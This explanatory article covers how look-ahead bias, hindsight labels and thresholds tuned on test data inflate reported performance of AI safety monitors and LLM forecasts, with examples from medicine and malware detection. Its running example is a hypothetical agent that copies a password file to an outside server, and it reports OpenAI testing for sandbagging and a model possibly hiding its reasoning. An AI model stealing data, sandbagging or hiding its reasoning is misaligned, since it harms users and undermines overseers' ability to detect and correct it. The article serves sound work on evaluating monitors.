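# Look-ahead bias and threshold overfitting in tests of AI monitors and forecasts

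## What are look-ahead bias and threshold overfitting?

Look-ahead bias and threshold overfitting are testing errors that make a prediction or detection method look better than it will be in use. Look-ahead bias means testing a method on the past with information that became available only later. Threshold overfitting means choosing an alarm threshold to suit a dataset and then reporting performance on that same dataset. The first term comes from finance and the second from medicine. Both errors now matter in artificial intelligence, where companies run automatic monitors over their AI systems and researchers test how well language models forecast events that have already happened.

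### One monitor and its numbers

Suppose a company lets an AI agent write and run code on its servers, and wants to know when the agent does something harmful, such as copying passwords. It builds a monitor, which is a system that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. This monitor gives the transcript of each task a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and a human reviews the transcripts that score above the threshold. The company reports that the monitor catches 90% of harmful cases at a 5% false-alarm rate.

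The company is hypothetical, but the design is common. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a language model that reads agent transcripts, without the agent's private reasoning, and returns a score from 1 to 10. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations), followed by a model-based reviewer and then human responders. OpenAI tests it partly on recorded incidents.

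The 90% is the detection rate, the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The 5% is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. If the test set, which the developer keeps back for the final measurement, holds 200 harmful and 2,000 harmless transcripts, then the monitor flagged 180 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones. Neither rate reflects how rare harm is. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. When there are 100 harmless cases for every malicious one, this detector produces 100 false alarms for every 99 correct detections.

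Both rates move with the threshold. Researchers often prefer a summary that involves no threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a harmful case and S⁻ that of a harmless one. If two harmful transcripts score 80 and 60, and three harmless ones score 70, 20 and 10, the harmful transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform badly at a particular alarm threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a test of one monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 that caught none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

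The developer should set the threshold using a calibration set, which is kept separate from the monitor's training and test cases. With 1,000 harmless calibration transcripts, the developer can put the threshold at the 51st-highest score, so that 50 transcripts, or 5%, score above it (if there are no ties). *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared statistical methods for live monitoring and found that calibrating a single threshold was simple and effective.

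### Five places where later information can enter

The hypothetical monitor has a history, and the dates matter.

| 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| January to May | The team collects transcripts, and reviewers label them harmful or harmless |
| June | The team trains the monitor on some transcripts and sets the threshold on others |
| 1 July | The monitor is ready for use, but nobody switches it on |
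| July to September | The agent produces the transcripts that will form the test set |
| October | The team runs the test |
| November | The developer publishes "90% at 5%" |

The October exercise is a backtest, a test of how a method would have performed in the past. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, calls a backtest "a claim about a decision that was never made". The claim holds only if the test uses no information from after a set date, called the as-of date. For the monitor's training and threshold, that date is 1 July. For the monitor's input on a single transcript, it is when the monitor would have scored that transcript.

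Look-ahead bias most obviously enters a test through the inputs. Suppose each transcript's record includes the status of the user's account, and in August the company suspended several users over what their agents had done in July. The "suspended" status would make those users' July transcripts easy for a monitor to flag. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, cite a similar medical study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Fonseca distinguishes the time that a piece of data describes from the time it becomes available. The account status is attached to a July transcript, but a July decision may not use it because it became available in August.

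Labels also change over time. An incident in August might reveal that a command which looked routine in April was part of a data theft, and reviewers might then correct the April labels. If the team retrains the monitor on the corrected labels and still dates it 1 July, the monitor has learned from a discovery made in August. Using corrected labels to score the test is usually right, because scoring requires the correct answers. Arp and colleagues advise delaying labelling until the labels are stable, which is good advice for scoring, but a backtested monitor has to be trained on the labels that existed on the as-of date.

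The choice of cases can also distort a test. By October the company knows of 200 harmful transcripts from the summer because somebody noticed them. Harm that nobody noticed is either missing from the test or labelled "harmless", and it may well be the hardest to detect. OpenAI has acknowledged a limit of this kind. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the company could not yet confidently measure how often its monitor missed misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic. Testers can add to the problem by dropping transcripts on which reviewers disagreed. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

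Look-ahead bias can also enter a fourth way, through the threshold. For example, the June threshold of 70 might catch 93% of the harmful summer transcripts but flag 8% of the harmless ones. The team then raises the threshold to 74, which catches 90% and flags 5%, and publishes those figures. The published 5% is hardly a measurement, because the team adjusted the threshold until it got that result. An operator who had switched the monitor on in July would have used the threshold of 70 and had 160 false alarms instead of 100.

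Even if everything else is clean, the team can still choose which result to publish after seeing them all. Suppose it tried 20 changes to the monitor, all of them useless, and ran a significance test on each at the conventional 5% level, at which a useless change passes one time in twenty. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 changes fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

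1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A team that reports only its best variant thus has a 64% chance of announcing an improvement that does not exist. Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. Every variant whose result someone looked at counts as a trial, even if nobody reported it. Variants of one monitor, run on the same transcripts, are rarely independent, and without independence the chance could be anywhere from 5%, if the tests all pass or fail together, to 100%. The same arithmetic applies to alarms within one long task. Gao calculates that a harmless task with 20 independent 5% chances of setting off a monitor will do so 64.2% of the time.

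### The exact definitions, and how the two errors come apart

Fonseca defines look-ahead bias in a form that a program can check. Each datum is a value v paired with the time α at which it became available, and a decision at time t may use the datum only if α ≤ t. If the decision at t can ever differ between two histories that agree on everything available by then, later information has entered the test. Fonseca proves that no program can certify every conceivable data pipeline as clean in this sense. However, a fast check exists for pipelines in which the time a datum becomes available does not depend on the values of other data, as is the case for most real pipelines. Fonseca's checker caught all 33 planted leaks, while a detector that compares pairs of runs missed 18.

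Threshold overfitting occurs when a tester chooses a monitor's threshold and reports its results on the same dataset, whatever the dates of the data. Suppose the tester picks the threshold with the highest measured detection rate among those with a measured false-alarm rate of at most 5%, then reports both rates. Each measured rate is the true rate plus some chance error, and the search favours thresholds where these errors make the monitor look better. On new cases, the chance errors are independent of that choice, so results are worse on average than those reported.

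Moving the threshold from 70 to 74 in October involved both look-ahead bias and threshold overfitting. Threshold overfitting can also occur alone. For example, a hospital might give 100 patients a blood test, establish the same day which of them are ill, pick the cut-off that best separates the ill patients from the rest, and report the accuracy of that cut-off on the same 100 patients. This involves no look-ahead bias, because the hospital isn't simulating a past decision or using data from the future.

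A real example of look-ahead bias without threshold overfitting comes from the Toronto stock market. In 1994, three researchers proposed buying the ten stocks with the strongest recent returns each quarter. They reported a return of 41.2% a year from 1978 to 1992, when the market returned 13.1%. Their rule had no tuned threshold, but it chose only among companies that were in the TSE 100 index at the end of 1993, some of which had been tiny and had reached the index by growing enormously. Kan and Kirikos (1995), in *Biases in Evaluating Trading Strategies*, applied the same rule to the 100 largest companies at each date. It earned 16.76% a year from 1976 to early 1991, against 14.2% for the market. Because the periods differ, it is fairer to compare the margins over the market, which fell from 28 percentage points in the original test to under 3 in the corrected one.

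Arp and colleagues treat tuning a threshold on test data as a special case of what they call data snooping, but they list it separately because it can easily inflate results. Strictly separating the data is enough to prevent it, whereas other kinds of snooping are often hard to remove.

Look-ahead bias is hard to avoid when testing language models. Each model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing, and a model with a September cutoff may have read about what happened in July. It may also have read accounts written with hindsight, as *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out. Inspecting the test's code won't reveal this. In trading backtests in *DatedGPT* (2026), most of the models did better when their training text ran past the as-of date, the date on which the forecast is supposed to be made. According to *Summoning the Oracle to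 Slay It* (2026), only the period after the cutoff is free of the bias, and that period is too short for reliable statistics.

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25, and a model whose training data included the outcomes can score close to 0 with no forecasting skill.

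### Noise, copied questions and a changing world

A monitor can also perform worse in use than in testing because of sampling noise, which is separate from both errors. With 200 harmful cases, a measured detection rate of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2 points, so the true rate plausibly lies anywhere from 86% to 94%. Noise can make the measured rate too high or too low, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Threshold overfitting shrinks too, because it comes from fitting the threshold to that noise. In *Data driven cutoff selection for the patient health questionnaire*, a study of a screening test for depression, the overstatement of the detection rate fell from 6.4 points with 100 participants to 1.8 with 1,000. Look-ahead bias does not shrink with more data, so a test on a million transcripts that included the account-status field would still give the wrong detection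 rate, though with a very small standard error.

Training data can also contain copies of test questions, a separate fault that researchers often call contamination. If an April transcript is in both the training set and the test set, the monitor may have memorised it, even though all the information was available well before 1 July. Contamination overlaps with look-ahead bias when a language model's training data include a test published after the as-of date.

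The data may also change after the test. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set monitor thresholds for 1% false alarms on one collection of chatbot conversations, and the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a rule that raised no false alarms during calibration flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of another's after the request templates and source formats changed. Such increases can happen even if nobody tunes a threshold on the test data. Trying the threshold of 74 on a fresh batch of summer transcripts would help the hypothetical company separate the two explanations. If the threshold flags clearly more than 5% of harmless cases there, the team fitted it too closely to the test set. If it does so only in December, the traffic has changed.

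Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage when the test data differ from the population that the developer's claim is about. They treat failure on a population outside the claim as a related but distinct limitation. A developer who tests on coding tasks and claims a 5% rate for all agent traffic could have avoided the error by limiting the claim to coding tasks.

### Where the terms come from

"Look-ahead bias" is a term from the study of trading strategies. An early use is in Banz and Breen's *Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data* (1986). Companies publish their accounts some months after the financial year ends, so a backtest that trades on those figures from the last day of the year uses numbers that investors did not yet have. Banz and Breen compared portfolios chosen from COMPUSTAT, a standard database of company accounts, with portfolios chosen from a database without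 this bias, and found significantly different returns.

Machine-learning researchers usually speak of leakage, which means that a test includes information the method would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields in which leakage affected 329 papers. Arp and colleagues found data snooping at least partly present in 73% of 30 leading computer-security papers, and *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found leakage in over 20% of the papers it reviewed on language models and security. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed 80 studies of AI trading agents, 50 of which reported splitting their data in time order. These counts cover many kinds of leakage, so they don't show how common look-ahead bias is on its own.

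"Threshold overfitting" comes from studies of medical tests, where researchers must decide which reading counts as positive. Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn’t fit all*, reviewed the methodological literature and concluded that studies frequently derive a threshold and evaluate it on the same patients, which inflates both sensitivity (the detection rate) and specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears). The article is a narrative review, so "frequently" is a judgement and not a measured rate. It proposes five safeguards:

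1. Authors declare clearly whether they fixed the threshold in advance.
2. They justify the choice.
3. They validate the threshold on independent data.
4. They report performance across the full range of thresholds.
5. Reviewers apply tools for assessing bias rigorously.

The fifth responds to a mistake that reviewers of medical studies make with QUADAS-2, a checklist that covers whether the authors specified their threshold beforehand. Arredondo Montero found that reviewers often took a stated threshold as proof that the authors had fixed it in advance, and rated the risk of bias as low.

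## How do hindsight labels make a monitor look better than it is?

A hindsight label is one that a reviewer assigns after learning how a case turned out. Most labels in a backtest are of this kind. The hypothetical company's reviewers labelled the summer transcripts after the events, with each complete transcript available to them. Suppose the company now wants a monitor that alerts someone while the agent is still working, early enough to stop it. That monitor would have much less information than the reviewers did, and a careless test can score it as if it had the same information.

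### Early steps, labelled by someone who knows the ending

An agent lists the files in a folder at step 3 of a 20-step task and copies a password file to an outside server at step 18. A reviewer who has read to the end will probably label step 3 as preparation for the theft, although thousands of harmless tasks begin with the same command. If the monitor raised a false alarm at step 3, it will then be counted as a correct detection.

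Some test designers give every step the verdict on the whole task instead of labelling each step separately, which can have a large effect on the score. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict when an AI agent is about to fail at its task. Failure is a different target from harm, but it raises the same labelling question. They used about 62,000 recorded runs and trained separate monitors for several ways of labelling a step. Under the strictest, a step counts as positive only if the run fails within three more steps, while under the loosest, every step of a failed run does.

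On a set of command-line tasks, the monitor's average precision was 0.56 with the strictest labels and 0.96 with the loosest. Average precision measures how well the scores rank positive steps above the others, and random guessing scores roughly the share of steps that are positive. That share rose from 7% with the strictest labels to 76% with the loosest, so the score for guessing would have risen from about 0.07 to 0.76. Huang and colleagues report the shares beside the scores, but a reader who saw only the 0.96 would think the monitor was far better than it is.

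Late labels can also get into the training data. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) describes a malware detector that its developers retrained every week and tested on the week that followed. At a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the detector appeared to catch 91% of malware when trained on labels that were not yet available at the time, but only 72% without that error. The late labels therefore made its misses look about a third as common as they were. Antivirus programs often fail to recognise a new malicious file at first, so a label looked up later can include information that nobody had that week.

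### A verdict on the whole transcript, for a monitor that decides halfway

Suppose the monitor raises its first alarm at step 19, just after the passwords were stolen. A test that compares one label with one alarm per transcript counts this as a success, because the transcript is harmful and the monitor flagged it. That is correct for a team that reviews transcripts the next day, but the alarm came too late to help a team that wanted to prevent the theft.

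Huang and colleagues therefore measured how much of a failing run was left when the first alarm came. One baseline, a standard statistical method that looks for unusual mixes of actions, flagged every failing run on three of their four benchmarks, but with an average of only 4% to 8% of the run left. Their own monitors showed a trade-off between catching more failures and catching them earlier. On customer-service tasks, the monitor trained to predict failure within three steps flagged 99.7% of failing runs, with an average of 17% of the run left. The one trained to predict eventual failure flagged only 88%, but with 55% left. The better choice depends on how fast the operator can react.

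The monitor's inputs must also exclude information from later in the run. In *PrefixGuard*, the monitor receives only the steps taken so far. Huang and colleagues use the outcome to define the training target and score the result, and the monitor never receives the run's total length. Run length is easy to leak by accident. A field such as "step 18 of 20" reveals that the run will end at step 20, which nobody knows during a live task. Huang and colleagues also set their alarm thresholds on separate calibration runs. Every task in their test set appeared in training, though in different runs, and they have not measured performance on unfamiliar tasks.

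Counting detections and false alarms in different units can also make a monitor look better than it is. Gao calculates that a monitor that raises alarms at random on 5% of steps will raise at least one in 64% of 20-step tasks, whether or not the task is harmful. A developer who counts detections by transcript and false alarms by step could report 64% detection at a 5% false-alarm rate for this random monitor.

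### Harm that nobody finds

Reviewers usually look only at what the monitor flags. Suppose the agent produces 100 harmful transcripts and the monitor flags 60 of them. Of the 40 it misses, 10 are discovered some other way, perhaps through a customer complaint, and the other 30 stay recorded as harmless. The company now knows of 70 harmful transcripts, so it calculates a detection rate of 60/70, or 86%, when the true rate is 60%.

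Medical researchers know this problem as partial verification. If d is the true detection rate and f is the share of missed cases that somebody eventually finds, then

apparent detection rate = d / (d + f(1 − d)).

The formula gives the true rate when f is 1, and 100% when f is 0, however bad the monitor is. A company that looks less hard for missed harm will therefore report a higher rate for the same monitor.

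The error also favors the monitor a company already uses. Suppose a new monitor would catch 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts. These include 48 of the 60 that the old monitor flagged and 32 of the 40 that it missed, 8 of which are among the 10 missed transcripts that came to light. Measured against the company's records, the new monitor catches 56 of 70, or 80%, which is below the old monitor's 86%. Its other 24 correct detections count as false alarms.

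Something similar can happen when employees supply the list of known cases. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that its employees flag independently. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, an analysis from the AI policy research centre GovAI, this reveals little if employees catch only the obvious cases. OpenAI and Anthropic also use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that testers write to contain harmful actions. The testers know how many they planted, so they can count every attack the monitor misses. But the resulting detection rate applies to real attacks only if the synthetic ones resemble them. GovAI also notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard transcripts that the monitor flagged.

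A company can instead review a random sample of the transcripts the monitor did not flag. Suppose there are 10,000 unflagged transcripts, 40 of them harmful, and reviewers read 1,000 chosen at random. They should find about 4, which scales up to 40 and gives the correct detection rate of 60%. But this estimate is rough, because finding 4 in 1,000 is compatible with anything from about 11 to 102 missed cases in total, and so with a detection rate between 37% and 85%. When harm is rare, narrowing that range requires reviewing many transcripts.

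### Cases kept because of how they turned out

Testers often also know the outcomes when they choose which cases to include. Suppose an agent tries to copy the password file but lacks permission. No theft took place, so the team leaves the transcript out of the harmful set. That set then contains only successful thefts, which involve more steps and leave more evidence for a monitor to find. Forecasting tests have a similar weakness when someone writes the questions after the outcomes are known.

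OpenAI found a less obvious version in its own work. The company tests how well a monitor can detect certain behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe tests in which a model attempts each problem 30 times normally and 30 times with an intervention meant to induce the behaviour. The measured effect is the difference between the two rates:

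measured effect = p̂₁ − p̂₀,

where p̂₁ is how often the behaviour occurred with the intervention and p̂₀ how often it occurred without. If the intervention changes nothing, it has induced no behaviour for a monitor to find. The researchers had therefore dropped every problem with a measured effect of zero or less.

That rule keeps too many problems, because chance pushes about half of the measured effects above zero when the true effect is zero. Guan and colleagues compared their naive rule with an "oracle" filter that uses the true effects, which are known only in a simulation. When no problem had any real effect, the oracle kept nothing and the naive rule kept many. In a second simulation, one problem in ten had a large effect. Out of 1,000 such problems, the oracle would keep 100, and the naive rule would keep those plus roughly 450 others, so about four in five of the problems it kept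 would have no real effect.

Requiring a bigger effect, such as one that exceeds 1.96 standard errors, removes most of the noise but exaggerates the effects that remain. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. If the behaviour occurs in half of all attempts with or without the intervention, and there are 30 attempts in each condition, the standard error is √(2 × 0.25 / 30), or about 13 percentage points. A problem with no real effect therefore passes the filter only if it shows an apparent effect of at least about 25 points.

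Guan and colleagues address this by splitting the attempts at random. They use 60% to decide whether a problem qualifies and the other 40% to calculate the metric, so a lucky result in the first part cannot inflate the second. The method still requires a positive effect in the second part, which reintroduces a little of the selection bias. The filter will also drop many real but weaker effects. In the example above, the first part has only 18 attempts on each side, so a problem needs an apparent effect of about 33 points to qualify.

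Choosing cases by their outcome makes the score an unreliable measure of what a monitor can do, but it doesn't always flatter the monitor. In OpenAI's real case, it made monitoring look worse. The company was testing for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Late in one large training run, the monitorability score seemed to collapse, which might have meant that the model was learning to hide its reasoning. But the model was not sandbagging on many of the problems that the rule had kept, so the metric penalised the monitor for missing behaviour that wasn't there. With the new filter, fewer than 10% of problems qualify from about training step 600 onwards, and OpenAI treats the score as too unreliable to report.

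### What malware researchers found

The best measurements of hindsight in testing come from malware detection, though the main ones are several years old. For *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They tested two published classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on different splits of this data. The usual method was tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts at random, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been tested. A classifier tested this way on apps from 2014 has already been trained on apps from 2016.

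The scores below are F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

| Training and test data | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenths of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

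Much of the drop occurs because malware comes in families of close variants. A random split nearly always puts some members of each family in the training data, but in real use new families keep appearing. Correcting the tests also changed which classifier scored highest. Of the three classifiers Pendlebury and colleagues compared, MaMaDroid had the highest published score, up to 0.99, but 86% of the apps in that test were malicious. When the share was a realistic 10%, MaMaDroid scored lowest on random splits, while Drebin and a deep-learning classifier scored about the same as each other. When the classifiers were also trained only on apps older than those in the test, the deep-learning classifier scored highest, averaging 0.64 over the two years.

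Part of the fall from 0.91 to 0.58 comes from leaving a classifier unchanged for two years while malware evolves, which is not look-ahead bias in the narrow sense. The random split hides this decline. An operator might reduce it by retraining regularly, though according to the extended *TESSERACT* (2024), even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) also mixes the two effects. It tested malware classifiers that work on images of program files, and their accuracy was 45% on random splits and 21% when the test files came from later months. The share of test images with a near-copy in the training data also fell, from about 18% to 2%, so the drop in accuracy reflects both less leakage and newer malware.

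In some data the time order hardly matters. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports a similar comparison for detectors of network attacks. With the earliest 70% of each type of traffic used for training and the latest 30% for testing, detection of known attacks fell from 100% to 99.5% for one model and from 99.9% to 96.2% for another. The later traffic came from the same recordings, so it contained little that was new. We should expect a drop as large as the one in *TESSERACT* only where the detection target changes quickly.

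Arp and colleagues did not measure the effect of time order, and cite *TESSERACT* and earlier work for it. Two reviewers checked each of the 30 papers they studied for ten kinds of error, and every paper had at least three. Arp and colleagues did test the effect of the choice of cases. When the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, Drebin detected 96% of the malware. When both kinds came from Google's store, it detected 85%. In the mixed-store test, the web address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so Drebin had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

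Arp and colleagues also say that testers must not remove cases with uncertain labels from the test data. *TESSERACT* breaks this rule. It counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and it left out the roughly 13% in between. This was meant to avoid disadvantaging classifiers built around a different cut-off, but even the corrected 0.58 therefore excludes the doubtful apps. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two later datasets that both respect time order and have a realistic share of malware. Five classifiers all scored higher on the dataset that required 15 antivirus programs to agree than on the one that required four. Malware that 15 programs recognise may be easier to detect, though the datasets also differed in their app stores and in how they dated the apps.

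Chow and colleagues also found that the same selection rules produce different datasets depending on when researchers collect the data. They applied the rules of the second dataset, which covers 2014 to 2018, to an app archive as it stood in 2019 and in 2025. In the 2025 version, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already in the training data, because old malware keeps resurfacing and entering the archive.

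*Chasing Shadows* tested how the simplest kind of leakage affects language models. Adding 20% of the test data to a model's fine-tuning data raised its F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked. The paper also surveyed 72 other papers and found at least one of nine methodological faults in each. Those papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults they contained.

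Other sciences have had the same problem. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) revised an earlier count of affected papers from 329 to 294, but Kapoor and Narayanan's running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The list includes a review of studies that predict court decisions, which found faults in 156 of 171 papers, including the use of information from after the date of the prediction. In the 2023 paper's own case study, on predicting civil wars, every paper that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, contained leakage. One reached near-perfect accuracy using variables that were stand-ins for war itself. After correction, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan had to work through the code and data to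 find the errors, because none was visible from reading the papers.

### Are hindsight labels not simply more accurate?

Hindsight labels are often more accurate than the labels available at the time, so scoring should use the corrected labels. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

Hindsight makes the labels more accurate, which is a good reason to use it when judging the monitor, but not when choosing the monitor's inputs, its threshold or the test cases. The company could draw a random sample of the summer's transcripts without looking at how any of them ended. It could then run the monitor as it stood on 1 July, feeding it each transcript one step at a time and storing every score and alarm. Reviewers would then read each transcript to the end and label it, using all the later evidence they can find.

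Look-ahead bias in the threshold is easy to overlook. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes detectors of computer break-ins that set their thresholds using all the scores from the test period, or by assuming that the period contains an attack. When a detector goes live, its operator doesn't yet have those scores or know whether an attack will happen.

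That leaves step 3, where the agent listed the files. In hindsight, it was part of a theft, so a monitor that let it pass did miss something, but perhaps no reader could have known that at the time. The company can check by asking one reviewer to judge step 3 after reading only that far, and another to judge it after reading the whole transcript. If only the second reviewer calls the step harmful, the monitor probably couldn't have caught it by reading the transcript up to that point more carefully. It would need other evidence, such as the agent's earlier tasks.

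## What happens when the threshold is chosen on the test data?

In October the hypothetical company moved its alarm threshold from 70 to 74 to fit the test transcripts. Choosing a threshold this way makes a monitor look better than it is, by an amount that depends on the number of cases and the rule for picking the threshold. Medical researchers have measured the effect for the rule they use most. AI developers often use a rule that starts from a false-alarm budget, and a short calculation gives the exact effect for that rule.

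### Why the best threshold looks better than it is

Studies of depression questionnaires usually pick the cut-off with the highest Youden index:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

This is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A perfect test scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.

Suppose three cut-offs on a questionnaire all have a true index of 0.60. In a sample of 100 people, their measured values differ by chance and come out as 0.56, 0.61 and 0.66. The researcher picks the third cut-off and reports 0.66, but on new patients that cut-off will average 0.60.

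To put this generally, let J(t) be the true index at threshold t and Ĵ(t) the measured one. For any threshold fixed in advance, Ĵ(t) is right on average. The highest measured index is not:

E[max Ĵ(t)] ≥ max J(t)

In every sample, the highest measured index is at least as high as the measured index of the truly best threshold, and in some samples it is higher. The reported figure is therefore too high on average. The chosen threshold is also often not the truly best one, in which case its true index is lower than max J(t).

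Neighbouring thresholds classify nearly all cases the same way, so their errors are correlated. Picking the best of 20 thresholds on one questionnaire therefore inflates the result much less than picking the best of 20 unrelated tests would.

When few people in the sample are ill, most of the inflation is in the detection rate, or sensitivity. In a sample with 10 depressed people and 90 healthy ones, catching one more depressed person raises sensitivity by 10 points, while each extra false alarm lowers specificity by only 1.1 points. Lowering the cut-off to catch one more depressed person therefore raises the index if it adds fewer than nine false alarms. The chosen cut-off can thus depend on the scores of one or two people.

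### How large the bias is in medical tests

Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, simulated studies that pick the cut-off with the highest Youden index. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies with 40 participants reported about 90% for each, and studies with 200 reported 86%. At a given sample size, the shape of the score distribution made little difference.

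*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) used real answers instead. It pooled 100 studies of the questionnaire and treated the pool as the whole population. The pool had 44,503 participants, 4,541 of whom had major depression. The best cut-off in the pool was a score of 8 or more, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and picked the best cut-off in each sample. *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools* (Bhandari, Levis and colleagues, 2021) had done the same for the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, with 13,255 people.

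The table gives the average overstatement in percentage points, compared with the best cut-off in the population. A minus sign means the samples understated the figure.

| Participants per sample | PHQ-9 sensitivity | PHQ-9 specificity | Edinburgh sensitivity | Edinburgh specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | −1.3 |
| 200 | 4.9 | −0.3 | 4.2 | −1.1 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
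| 1,000 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 | −1.0 |

When Levis and colleagues instead applied the cut-off of 8 to every sample, the bias essentially disappeared. The largest average error in sensitivity was an underestimate of 0.8 points.

Part of the 6.4 points reflects a real difference rather than luck, because a cut-off of 6 gives higher sensitivity than a cut-off of 8, with more false alarms. Adding the sensitivity and specificity columns accounts for this trade-off and gives the overstatement of the Youden index. For the PHQ-9, the overstatement is 7.0 points with 100 participants and 1.2 with 1,000. For the Edinburgh scale, it is 5.2 and 0.4. A clinic that adopted one of these cut-offs would fall short of the published index by at least that much on average, because its cut-off could at most match the best one for the population.

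The cut-offs varied even more than the accuracy figures. With 100 participants, the "best" PHQ-9 cut-off ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of samples yielded 8. With 1,000, it ranged from 5 to 11, and a third of samples yielded 8. Even the samples that yielded 8 overstated its sensitivity on average, because a sample is more likely to yield 8 when 8 performs better in it by chance. On the Edinburgh scale, the share of samples that yielded the right cut-off rose from 30% with 100 participants to 71% with 1,000.

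The real PHQ-9 studies were small, with a median of 194 participants and 28 cases of depression, and their best cut-offs ran from 3 to 18. Levis and colleagues got a similar spread from samples of a single population, although researchers often explain such differences by saying that different groups of patients need different cut-offs. They also cite a review of 172 studies in which 76% found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one. In 40% of those, the researchers recommended using the new cut-off in their population.

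Choosing the threshold on separate data removes the bias from the reported score, and some tests of AI detectors do this. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads), tries every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 on a validation set. It then applies the threshold with the highest F1 score unchanged to the test set.

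A threshold can be poor even when it is tested fairly. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) sets each detector's threshold on 100 separate cases and freezes it before the main evaluation on 800. The results are free of threshold overfitting, but the depression studies suggest that a threshold picked from 100 cases may be some way from the best available. A detector could therefore do badly in such a test because of its threshold rather than the scores it assigns to cases.

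Leeflang and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the bias without a second dataset: assuming a particular distribution for the scores, leaving out one case at a time, and smoothing the curve of detection against false alarms. These methods were less biased, but they performed worse when their assumptions were wrong.

### Thresholds set to a false-alarm budget

A developer with a false-alarm budget chooses the threshold from the harmless cases alone. If the budget is 5%, the natural choice is the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of them, because it catches the most harm within the budget. Since the harmful cases don't influence this choice, it biases the measured false-alarm rate and not the detection rate.

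Suppose there are m harmless scores, and the alarm goes off for anything above the r-th highest. Then r − 1 of the m cases set it off, so the measured false-alarm rate is (r − 1)/m. Now a new harmless case arrives. If all m + 1 cases are independent draws from the same source and no two scores tie, the new case is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. It sets off the alarm if it takes one of the top r places. Therefore

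expected false-alarm rate on new cases = r / (m + 1).

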